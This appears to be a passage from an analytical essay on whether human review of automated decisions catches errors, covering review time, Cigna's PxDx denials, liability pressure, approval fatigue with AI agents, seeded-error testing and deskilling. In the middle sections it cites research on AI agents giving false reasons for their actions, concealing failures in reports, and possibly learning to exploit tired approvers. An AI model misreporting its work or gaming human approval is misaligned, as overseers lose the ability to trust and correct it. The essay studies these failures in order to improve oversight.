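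The reply is convincing for people who challenge a decision, but many won't. If 60 of the 300 people wrongly refused each month ask for a review, the other 240 will go without their money even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. People who don't ask are protected only if reviewers find errors unprompted, and Green's objection is largely right about them. It goes too far if it means that reviewers can never do this, since clinicians who read bowel videos with an AI's help did better than clinicians or the AI working alone. But an office that relies on its reviewers should have to show that they reduce errors. Green would require such evidence before adoption, which none of the four legal tests does.

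## What reviewers need to do the job

To reduce errors, reviewers need time to read each case, evidence to check it against, the skill to decide it themselves and the authority to change the result. The organisation has to provide all four. An experienced caseworker who gets only a few seconds per claim, for example, can't use that experience.

### Time

Suppose the benefits office has 600 reviewer-hours a month. The time for each claim depends on how many claims it reviews and how many people read each one:

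| Claims reviewed | Minutes per claim with one reader | Minutes per reader with two |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| The 2,000 sent to reviewers by the routing rule | 18 | 9 |
| Only the 700 refusals | 51 | 26 |

The real figures would be lower, because reviewers also take breaks, attend training and write to claimants.

The office can find out how much time a claim needs by timing its caseworkers while they decide the test claims for its human baseline. If a careful decision takes 15 minutes, 600 hours are enough for 2,400 claims. Reviewing all 10,000 in that time would leave 3.6 minutes per claim, about a quarter of what reviewers need. A reviewer who spent an hour on a complicated claim would use up the time for nearly 17 claims, so a reviewer with a daily target has a reason to hurry through the claims that most need checking.

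The best-known example of hurried review comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Its PxDx system compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that when the two didn't match, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 18,000 hours if each denial had taken 3.6 minutes.

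The time saved made small claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each claim had received an ordinary review, the policy would probably have cost more than it saved.

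In its public response, Cigna calls PxDx a simple way to speed up payments. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks. The check happens after treatment, so it doesn't keep anyone from getting care, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team that created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

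Cigna doesn't say how many of the denials were wrong. A code-matching rule may be right most of the time, but doctors who never open a file can't find the exceptions. That leaves patients and their own doctors to correct the errors, and Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal.

The courts haven't yet decided whether this was lawful. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx, and ruled that those three couldn't sue over its use (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025)). According to Courthouse News, the judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs pursue a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. Those plaintiffs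 alleged that their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and the judge reasoned that a director who merely "pushes the button" wouldn't satisfy that wording.

At that stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. Cigna (2025) has since denied both that its decisions on these claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides asked for slightly later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

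### Information

Checking the same records again may only repeat the first mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a patient in ProPublica's report, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his own doctor had found the deficiency through that test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and decided that the test had been necessary.

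Reviewers need evidence from outside the system, and the system's own explanation is a poor substitute. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave reasons that weren't the actual causes of their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

Reviewers also need to know where the system tends to fail. The benefits office's refusals are wrong far more often than its approvals, so reviewers should find more errors per hour by checking refusals. If the office has also learned that the system often misreads irregular income, reviewers can check the income information first.

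Some errors happen before a case reaches reviewers. Suppose the office's website automatically turns away applicants whose documents look incomplete. These people never appear among the 10,000 claims, so reviewers could correct every error in their queue without helping any of them. The office should tell reviewers how many cases each earlier step removed and let them examine a sample of those cases.

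### Skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the system. Experience helped radiologists reject wrong mammogram ratings, but a skilled reviewer still needs enough time and information. One doctor in ProPublica's report had been a medical director at Cigna for over 30 years and denied more than 63,000 PxDx claims in two months.

Reviewers' skills may also fade. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on automation get less practice and become worse at noticing when it fails. They cite studies of lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. Some of this evidence is indirect. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show they would be worse at checking someone else's essay. Many of the studies also concern people who use AI for their own work,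 so they can't separate the effect of reviewing from the effect of delegating.

The risk is still serious enough to justify regular practice, which takes little time. If the office's reviewers spent 5% of their 600 hours deciding claims without the system, they would decide 120 claims a month at 15 minutes each, and the office would have an up-to-date measure of their unaided accuracy. New recruits need this practice most, since they may never have decided a claim by themselves.

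### Authority

The right to override a system is of little use if overriding takes too much effort. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that a reviewer may have to justify disagreement more fully than agreement. At the benefits office, where reviewers have 3.6 minutes per claim, a ten-minute form for each override would take up the time for nearly three other claims.

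The UK data protection regulator expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them (ICO's *Human review*). Such a log helps them find faults in the system, but it adds to the work of disagreeing with it. Asking reviewers for a one-line reason for every decision, whether or not they agree with the system, could reduce this imbalance.

The ICO also wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decision-making. That influence matters most when one fault affects many claims. If the system starts applying last year's income limit, a reviewer who can only correct claims one at a time will keep finding the same error while other claimants receive wrong letters.

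### When overruling an AI is the bigger risk

A reviewer with full authority may still hesitate to disagree with the machine if doing so brings more blame than agreeing. Research with mock jurors suggests that doctors have this problem, according to the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In the study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

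In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed. About 56% did so when the case didn't mention AI, and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the missed-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Jurors were more lenient toward radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that some jurors whose case included a correct AI warning learned that half of such warnings are false alarms. Some jurors whose case involved an AI that also missed the problem learned that only 1% of its all-clear results are wrong. In the brain-bleed case, learning the 1% figure lowered the share siding with the patient from a half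 to a third, perhaps because jurors assumed that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must be hard to see.

The radiologist was wrong in every version of the case, so the study shows only how jurors judge failures. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm doesn't harm the patient and has little reason to expect a lawsuit. But a doctor deciding whether to dismiss a warning doesn't yet know if it's a false alarm, so ordering another scan is the safe choice for the doctor, even if half of those scans turn out to be unnecessary.

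Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a case in which following the AI could also lead to harm. A physician gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, after an AI had recommended one of the two, and the patient got worse. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was. Grouping the averages by the dose the patient received shows what the AI's support was worth:

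| Participants | Dose given | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Non-standard | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In all six rows, participants rated the same treatment as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. But the same result suggests that doctors may be judged less reasonable when they overrule the AI, which could discourage them from correcting it. This pressure may not be limited to countries with juries, because German courts rely heavily on physicians as expert witnesses.

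The participants read short invented cases online and didn't deliberate as a real jury would. The differences in the chemotherapy study were also modest. Still, both studies found that people judge a doctor more harshly for departing from an AI's advice.

Hospitals can reduce the pressure by changing how doctors work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who read a scan once, with the AI's warning already there, had failed in the duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the warning. But the second reading takes time, and the study measured blame, not whether radiologists find more bleeds this way.

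In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Whether such laws would make it easier to overrule an AI depends on their wording. If they protect only clinicians who followed wrong advice, they would make agreeing with the AI even less legally risky than it already is.

### The European checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published the fullest practical list of working conditions for reviewers in May 2026. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment tool for those institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but DLA Piper recommends it to companies as well. Among other things, it asks for:

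| Condition | What the organisation should provide |
|---|---|
| Time | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and recovery periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions |
| Information | Plain-language reasons, confidence scores and a traceable basis for each decision |
| Skill | Training on known failures, rotation between tasks, and periodic tests without the system |
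| Authority | An explicit right to override, and the power to halt the whole system without reprisal |

After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. It should also reconsider its oversight procedures whenever the system changes, because an update can make reviewers' training obsolete.

The EDPS doesn't say how large a workload is too large, and some of its recommendations can conflict. It wants the interface to hide sensitive data that reviewers don't strictly need. That protects privacy, but former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they denied lacked basic facts about the patient. The EDPS also wants a formal process for settling disagreements between a reviewer and a highly confident system. If one person can approve the system's answer but an override has to go through this process, agreeing with the system becomes easier than overriding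 it.

The checklist calls for more than one reviewer, each working independently, for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. These include every benefit claim, so the office would need two reviewers for each of the 10,000 claims, and each reviewer would have 1.8 minutes per claim.

Using several reviewers for only the 2,000 routed claims is more realistic. If each reviewer catches 60% of errors and overrides 5% of correct decisions, one reviewer per claim leaves 318 errors a month. Now suppose two people review each claim and a third settles their disagreements. If their mistakes are independent, the majority catches 65% of errors but overrides only 0.7% of correct decisions, which leaves about 231 errors a month.

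The third reviewer would have to read about 300 claims, and the time for each reading would fall from 18 minutes to about 8. The improvement could disappear if reviewers do worse at that speed, or if they make the same mistakes because they had the same training. The improvement also depends on the second reviewer not seeing the first one's answer.

The EDPS warns that a system is deficient if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and that it shouldn't go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. The EDPS doesn't define "frequent". The benefits office's system is right on 96% of claims overall, but 300 of its 700 refusals are wrong.

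One remedy would be to let the system approve claims but never refuse them. Caseworkers would decide the other 700 from scratch, with 51 minutes for each. At their measured error rate of 6%, they would make 42 errors. Adding the system's 100 wrong approvals gives 142 errors, less than half the number that remain under the routing rule with one reviewer per claim. These claims are probably harder than average, so the true total would be higher, but caseworkers could get nearly a third of them wrong before the total reached that of the routing rule.

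### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent that writes software or manages email may ask its user for permission before it runs a command, changes a file or sends a message. These requests can be frequent, and most are harmless and look similar. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

All four conditions are hard to meet here. The user has other work to finish and loses time with every request. Much of the user's information comes from the agent itself, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A user may also lack the skill to judge a request, as when a developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The user can always say no, but a refusal delays the user's own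 project. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action not benefit from its approval, which rules out most people who work with an agent alone.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This risk is plausible, but they have not observed it.

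As with the benefits office's approvals, a high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is paying attention, because most requests are harmless. Developers would have to publish how many harmful requests users refused as well as how many requests they approved.

Asking less often gives the user more time for each request. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests take 100 minutes, which is enough for 20 requests at five minutes each. Asking selectively stops more harmful actions if

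g × c₁ > c₂,

where g is the share of harmful actions that still require approval, c₁ is the catch rate on those requests and c₂ is the catch rate when the user approves every step. If users catch 20% of harmful requests in 30 seconds and 60% in five minutes, the 20 requests have to include more than a third of the harmful actions. If they include 80%, the user stops 48% of harmful actions instead of 20%. These catch rates are invented, and a developer would need to measure them before choosing between the two approaches.

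The strongest argument for approving every step is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. Mitchell and colleagues make this point, yet they also recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval. These positions are compatible if the specification lists permitted actions rather than forbidden ones. For example, an agent might be allowed to read files and edit a copy of the project but have to ask before doing anything else, including anything nobody foresaw.

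For reversible work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit and then showing the user all the changes at once. Related edits are easier to judge together than one line at a time, and automated checks can handle whatever doesn't require judgement. But an early mistake may spread through later steps, so the units shouldn't be too long. Payments, deletions without a backup and messages to other people need approval beforehand, because reviewing them afterwards can't undo them.

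Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. Users may well learn which requests matter, but only if they find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

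## Testing whether the review works

The benefits office's 60% catch rate and 5% false override rate are assumptions. A real office has to measure these rates for its own reviewers, which amounts to running a human baseline in the workplace. The ICO warns in its audit toolkit that human review may not be effective without structured testing. The EDPS (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

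Reviewers' own impressions are a poor test of whether their review works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) therefore measures people's confidence separately from whether they fix a planted defect.

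### What override rates show

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. If reviewers change 1% of the office's 10,000 decisions, they make 100 changes. The system gets 400 decisions wrong, so even if every change is right, reviewers catch only a quarter of the errors.

Polish job centres had a similar override rate. From 2014, a scoring system sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a change. The override rate alone can't show how many errors the clerks missed, because that depends on how often the system was wrong.

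*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a system that is known to make errors isn't reviewing it. But a matching rate doesn't show that the review is good. Each of these three teams changes 4% of the office's decisions:

| | Errors fixed | Correct decisions made wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
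| Team A | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Team B | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Team C | 40 | 360 | 720 |

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends examining individual cases too. The office could have a senior caseworker decide a sample of the overridden claims again, without seeing the system's answer or the reviewer's. That would show how many of the changes were false overrides, but not how many errors the reviewers missed.

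Counting the errors that reviewers correct can even make worsening review look like progress. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers detect. If the office's catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, recorded errors would fall from 240 a month to 120. A manager might conclude that the system had improved, even though uncaught errors had risen from 160 to 280.

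### Planting errors in the queue

The office can measure the catch rate directly by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, in a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer misses one, the office must withdraw it before a letter goes out.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether it was artificial. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company has supported the UK's regulated scheme for over 20 years.

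Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the artificial items also tended to find more of the real ones. Those whose hit rate on the artificial items was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

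But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower hit rate than for artificial ones. One likely reason is that some of the images look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, in which screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

The office could make its seeds more realistic by reusing real errors from past claims, with new names and dates. These would still be errors somebody had noticed, so they may be easier to catch than the ones nobody has found. As Bainbridge observed about simulators, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also notes that tests with seeded defects can overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones.

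Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. At the airport, each of the two image libraries had about 1,000 images of only about 250 different objects, and the average screener saw 345 images every six months. The hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. They advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

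### How many seeds are enough

If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 85%, but the 95% interval runs from 64% to 95%. If the reviewer catches 85 of 100, the interval narrows to 77% to 91%.

Telling reviewers apart takes even more seeds. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener. In the last six months of the study it took 324, because most screeners did so well that their scores hardly differed. In that period, 82% of screeners saw fewer images than that.

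Suppose the office's five reviewers each read 400 of the 2,000 routed claims a month, and the office adds 3% more claims as seeds. At 18 minutes each, the 60 seeds take 18 of the team's 600 hours. Each reviewer sees only 12 seeds a month, so it would take about a year and a half for one reviewer to reach 214. The office can therefore follow the whole team's catch rate from month to month, but it shouldn't discipline anyone over a few missed seeds.

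Planting more errors would give quicker answers but change what the office is measuring. People object more readily when errors are common, and planting 300 among 10,000 claims with a 1% error rate would make errors about four times as common. Airports use seeding partly for this effect, to keep screeners alert. The measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one afterwards, should reduce this loss of trust, but reviewers may still override more correct decisions.

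### Estimating what two people missed

Planted errors can't show how many other errors are in the queue. The office can estimate that number by having two people check the same claims without seeing each other's answers. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 18 found by both. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 errors.

The first person found 18 of the second person's 24 errors, or 75%. If the first person also found 75% of all errors, the 30 they found imply a total of 40, so both missed 4. In general, if the two people find A and B errors and share C of them, the estimates are

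total = A × B / C

missed by both = (A − C) × (B − C) / C.

Polya (1976) derived these formulas for misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading*. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the estimate to a 1949 paper and notes that demographers use it to estimate the number of births, deaths and other vital events. Ecologists who count animals by catching, marking and releasing them call the method capture-recapture.

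The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the two people had shared 15 errors instead of 18, the estimated total would be 48 instead of 40. If they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. Someone also has to confirm that the reported errors are real.

Polya called it "an essential assumption" that one reader's chance of noticing a misprint is independent of the other's. The assumption fails when both people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the sample contains ten more errors that neither person could find because both learned the same outdated rule about savings. The three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 40, although the true total is 50 and the two people missed 14.

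The estimate can be too low even when both people have some chance of finding every error. For example, there might be 30 easy errors, which each person has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each person finds 33 errors, 25.5 of which the other also finds, so the estimated total is about 43 instead of 60. The overlap consists mostly of easy errors, which makes both people look more thorough than they are. It helps to choose two people with different training and to plant the kind of errors they are suspected of missing, to see whether either notices.

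Double checking takes many hours if errors are rare. At a 4% error rate, two people would each have to decide 1,000 claims to find about 40 errors, which would take them 500 hours between them at 15 minutes a claim. But 43% of the system's refusals are wrong, so they could find about 40 errors by deciding only about 93 refused claims, which would take about 47 hours. The office would learn a lot about wrong refusals this way, but nothing about wrong approvals.

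### Appeals and later outcomes

Successful appeals reveal errors that reviewers missed, sometimes through new evidence, but counting them is a poor way to judge the review. If the number of successful appeals falls from 40 a month to 20, reviewers may be catching more wrong refusals, or fewer claimants may be appealing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends also checking how accessible the process is, how often objections succeed, how often problems recur and whether a different person re-examines the case.

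The success rate of appeals may overstate how often refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases or good advice may be more likely to appeal. If 60 of 100 appeals succeed, the error rate among all refusals could still be below 60%. The office can estimate the error rate among refused claimants who didn't appeal by deciding a random sample of their claims again.

Wrong approvals rarely lead to appeals, so the office needs other evidence to find them, such as payslips or tax records that arrive months later. It should check a random sample of approvals against these records. If it investigates only claimants who already look suspicious, it will mostly learn about the kinds of error it expects. Errors found through appeals and these records can also become new seeds.

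### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who passes every test this year may do worse in five years. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a machine may have become an inexperienced one. People also recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands the most skill. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation couldn't be expected to have them.

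*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported what may be the first evidence from patient care that doctors lose skill after working with AI. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

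The fall in detection is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

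Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI in the second period, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. One would expect this if the patients or the working conditions had changed for everyone. Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge that rates at the clinics that started highest may have fallen back towards their usual level.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

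| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after using AI than before. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough that their performance could have fallen by about five points. The less experienced doctors gained months of practice during the study, which could have hidden a decline.

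Pedersen and colleagues note that the two results could differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer had it. Regular use may make people less attentive when the tool is off, without destroying their skill, and the effect may fade once the tool is gone. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI didn't decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in trainees' later colonoscopies.

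In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* could still cite only the Polish study as evidence of a loss of unaided skill. Budzyń and two colleagues had themselves called that study "hypothesis-generating" in a December 2025 reply to letters about it. Lasting loss of skill from AI is therefore plausible but unproven. None of these doctors had a job that consisted only of approving a machine's decisions, which would give them much less practice than colonoscopy does.

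### What unaided tests can prevent

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of manual control in each shift.

Deciding some claims without the system helps reviewers keep the skills they practice, and the results can reveal a decline in those skills. But one month's test is too small to show much. If the office's reviewers decide 120 claims a month without the system and get 7 wrong, their true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. A year of monthly results like these would narrow the range to between 4.7% and 7.2%.

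A caseworker may decide every test claim correctly when working without the system and still approve the system's answers without reading them. The office therefore also needs to plant errors among those answers and check whether caseworkers catch them. If caseworkers catch fewer planted errors but do as well as ever without the system, they probably have too little time or trust the system too much. If both results get worse, they may be losing skill, and more practice would help more than a warning about automation bias.

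Reviewers also can't learn the job from occasional tests alone. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so a recruit who has never decided claims needs a period of ordinary casework first.

A benefits office that relies on human review must keep its reviewers able to decide claims themselves, because their task is to notice when the system has decided a claim wrongly. Not every old skill is worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over time, the newer techniques became able to handle many of those complications too.

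### When to change the review

The office should test the review again whenever the system is updated, because the new version may make different errors. If the seeded errors are copied from the old version's mistakes, reviewers could keep catching them at the same rate while missing the new ones. The EDPS checklist also calls for reconsidering oversight after an update. Until the office has results for the new version, it could send reviewers a larger random sample of claims.

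A falling catch rate should also trigger a change, but only if the fall is larger than chance would explain. If reviewers catch 85 of 100 seeds in one period and 75 of 100 in the next, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of about ±11 points, so chance could explain it. With 200 seeds in each period, the margin would be about ±8 points, and the same fall would be good evidence of a decline. The office should decide beforehand how large a fall requires action, and should check whether the workload has grown before it acts.

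The hardest case is a system that outperforms its reviewers. A reviewer of benefit claims can still correct such a system when they have evidence it lacked, such as a missing payslip. Bainbridge's view that a person checking a computer that makes better decisions than people has "an impossible task" is therefore too pessimistic for these claims. The office can test whether review helps by deciding overridden claims afresh. If more than half of the overrides are wrong, as they are when the invented office reviews every claim, the review is adding errors. The office should then limit review to the claims where people improve the result, and move the remaining staff to appeals and random checks.

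Dropping case-by-case review altogether requires much stronger evidence. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q audits with no errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. That is 300 audits for q = 1% and about 3,000 for q = 0.1%. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A system that gets 4% of claims wrong would almost certainly fail either test.

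An office can justify running some systems without a reviewer even though they make more errors than that. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people for diabetic eye disease, with no specialist rereading the images. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both rates met targets set before the trial. An office that runs a system this way should continue random audits and repeat the full test when the system changes.
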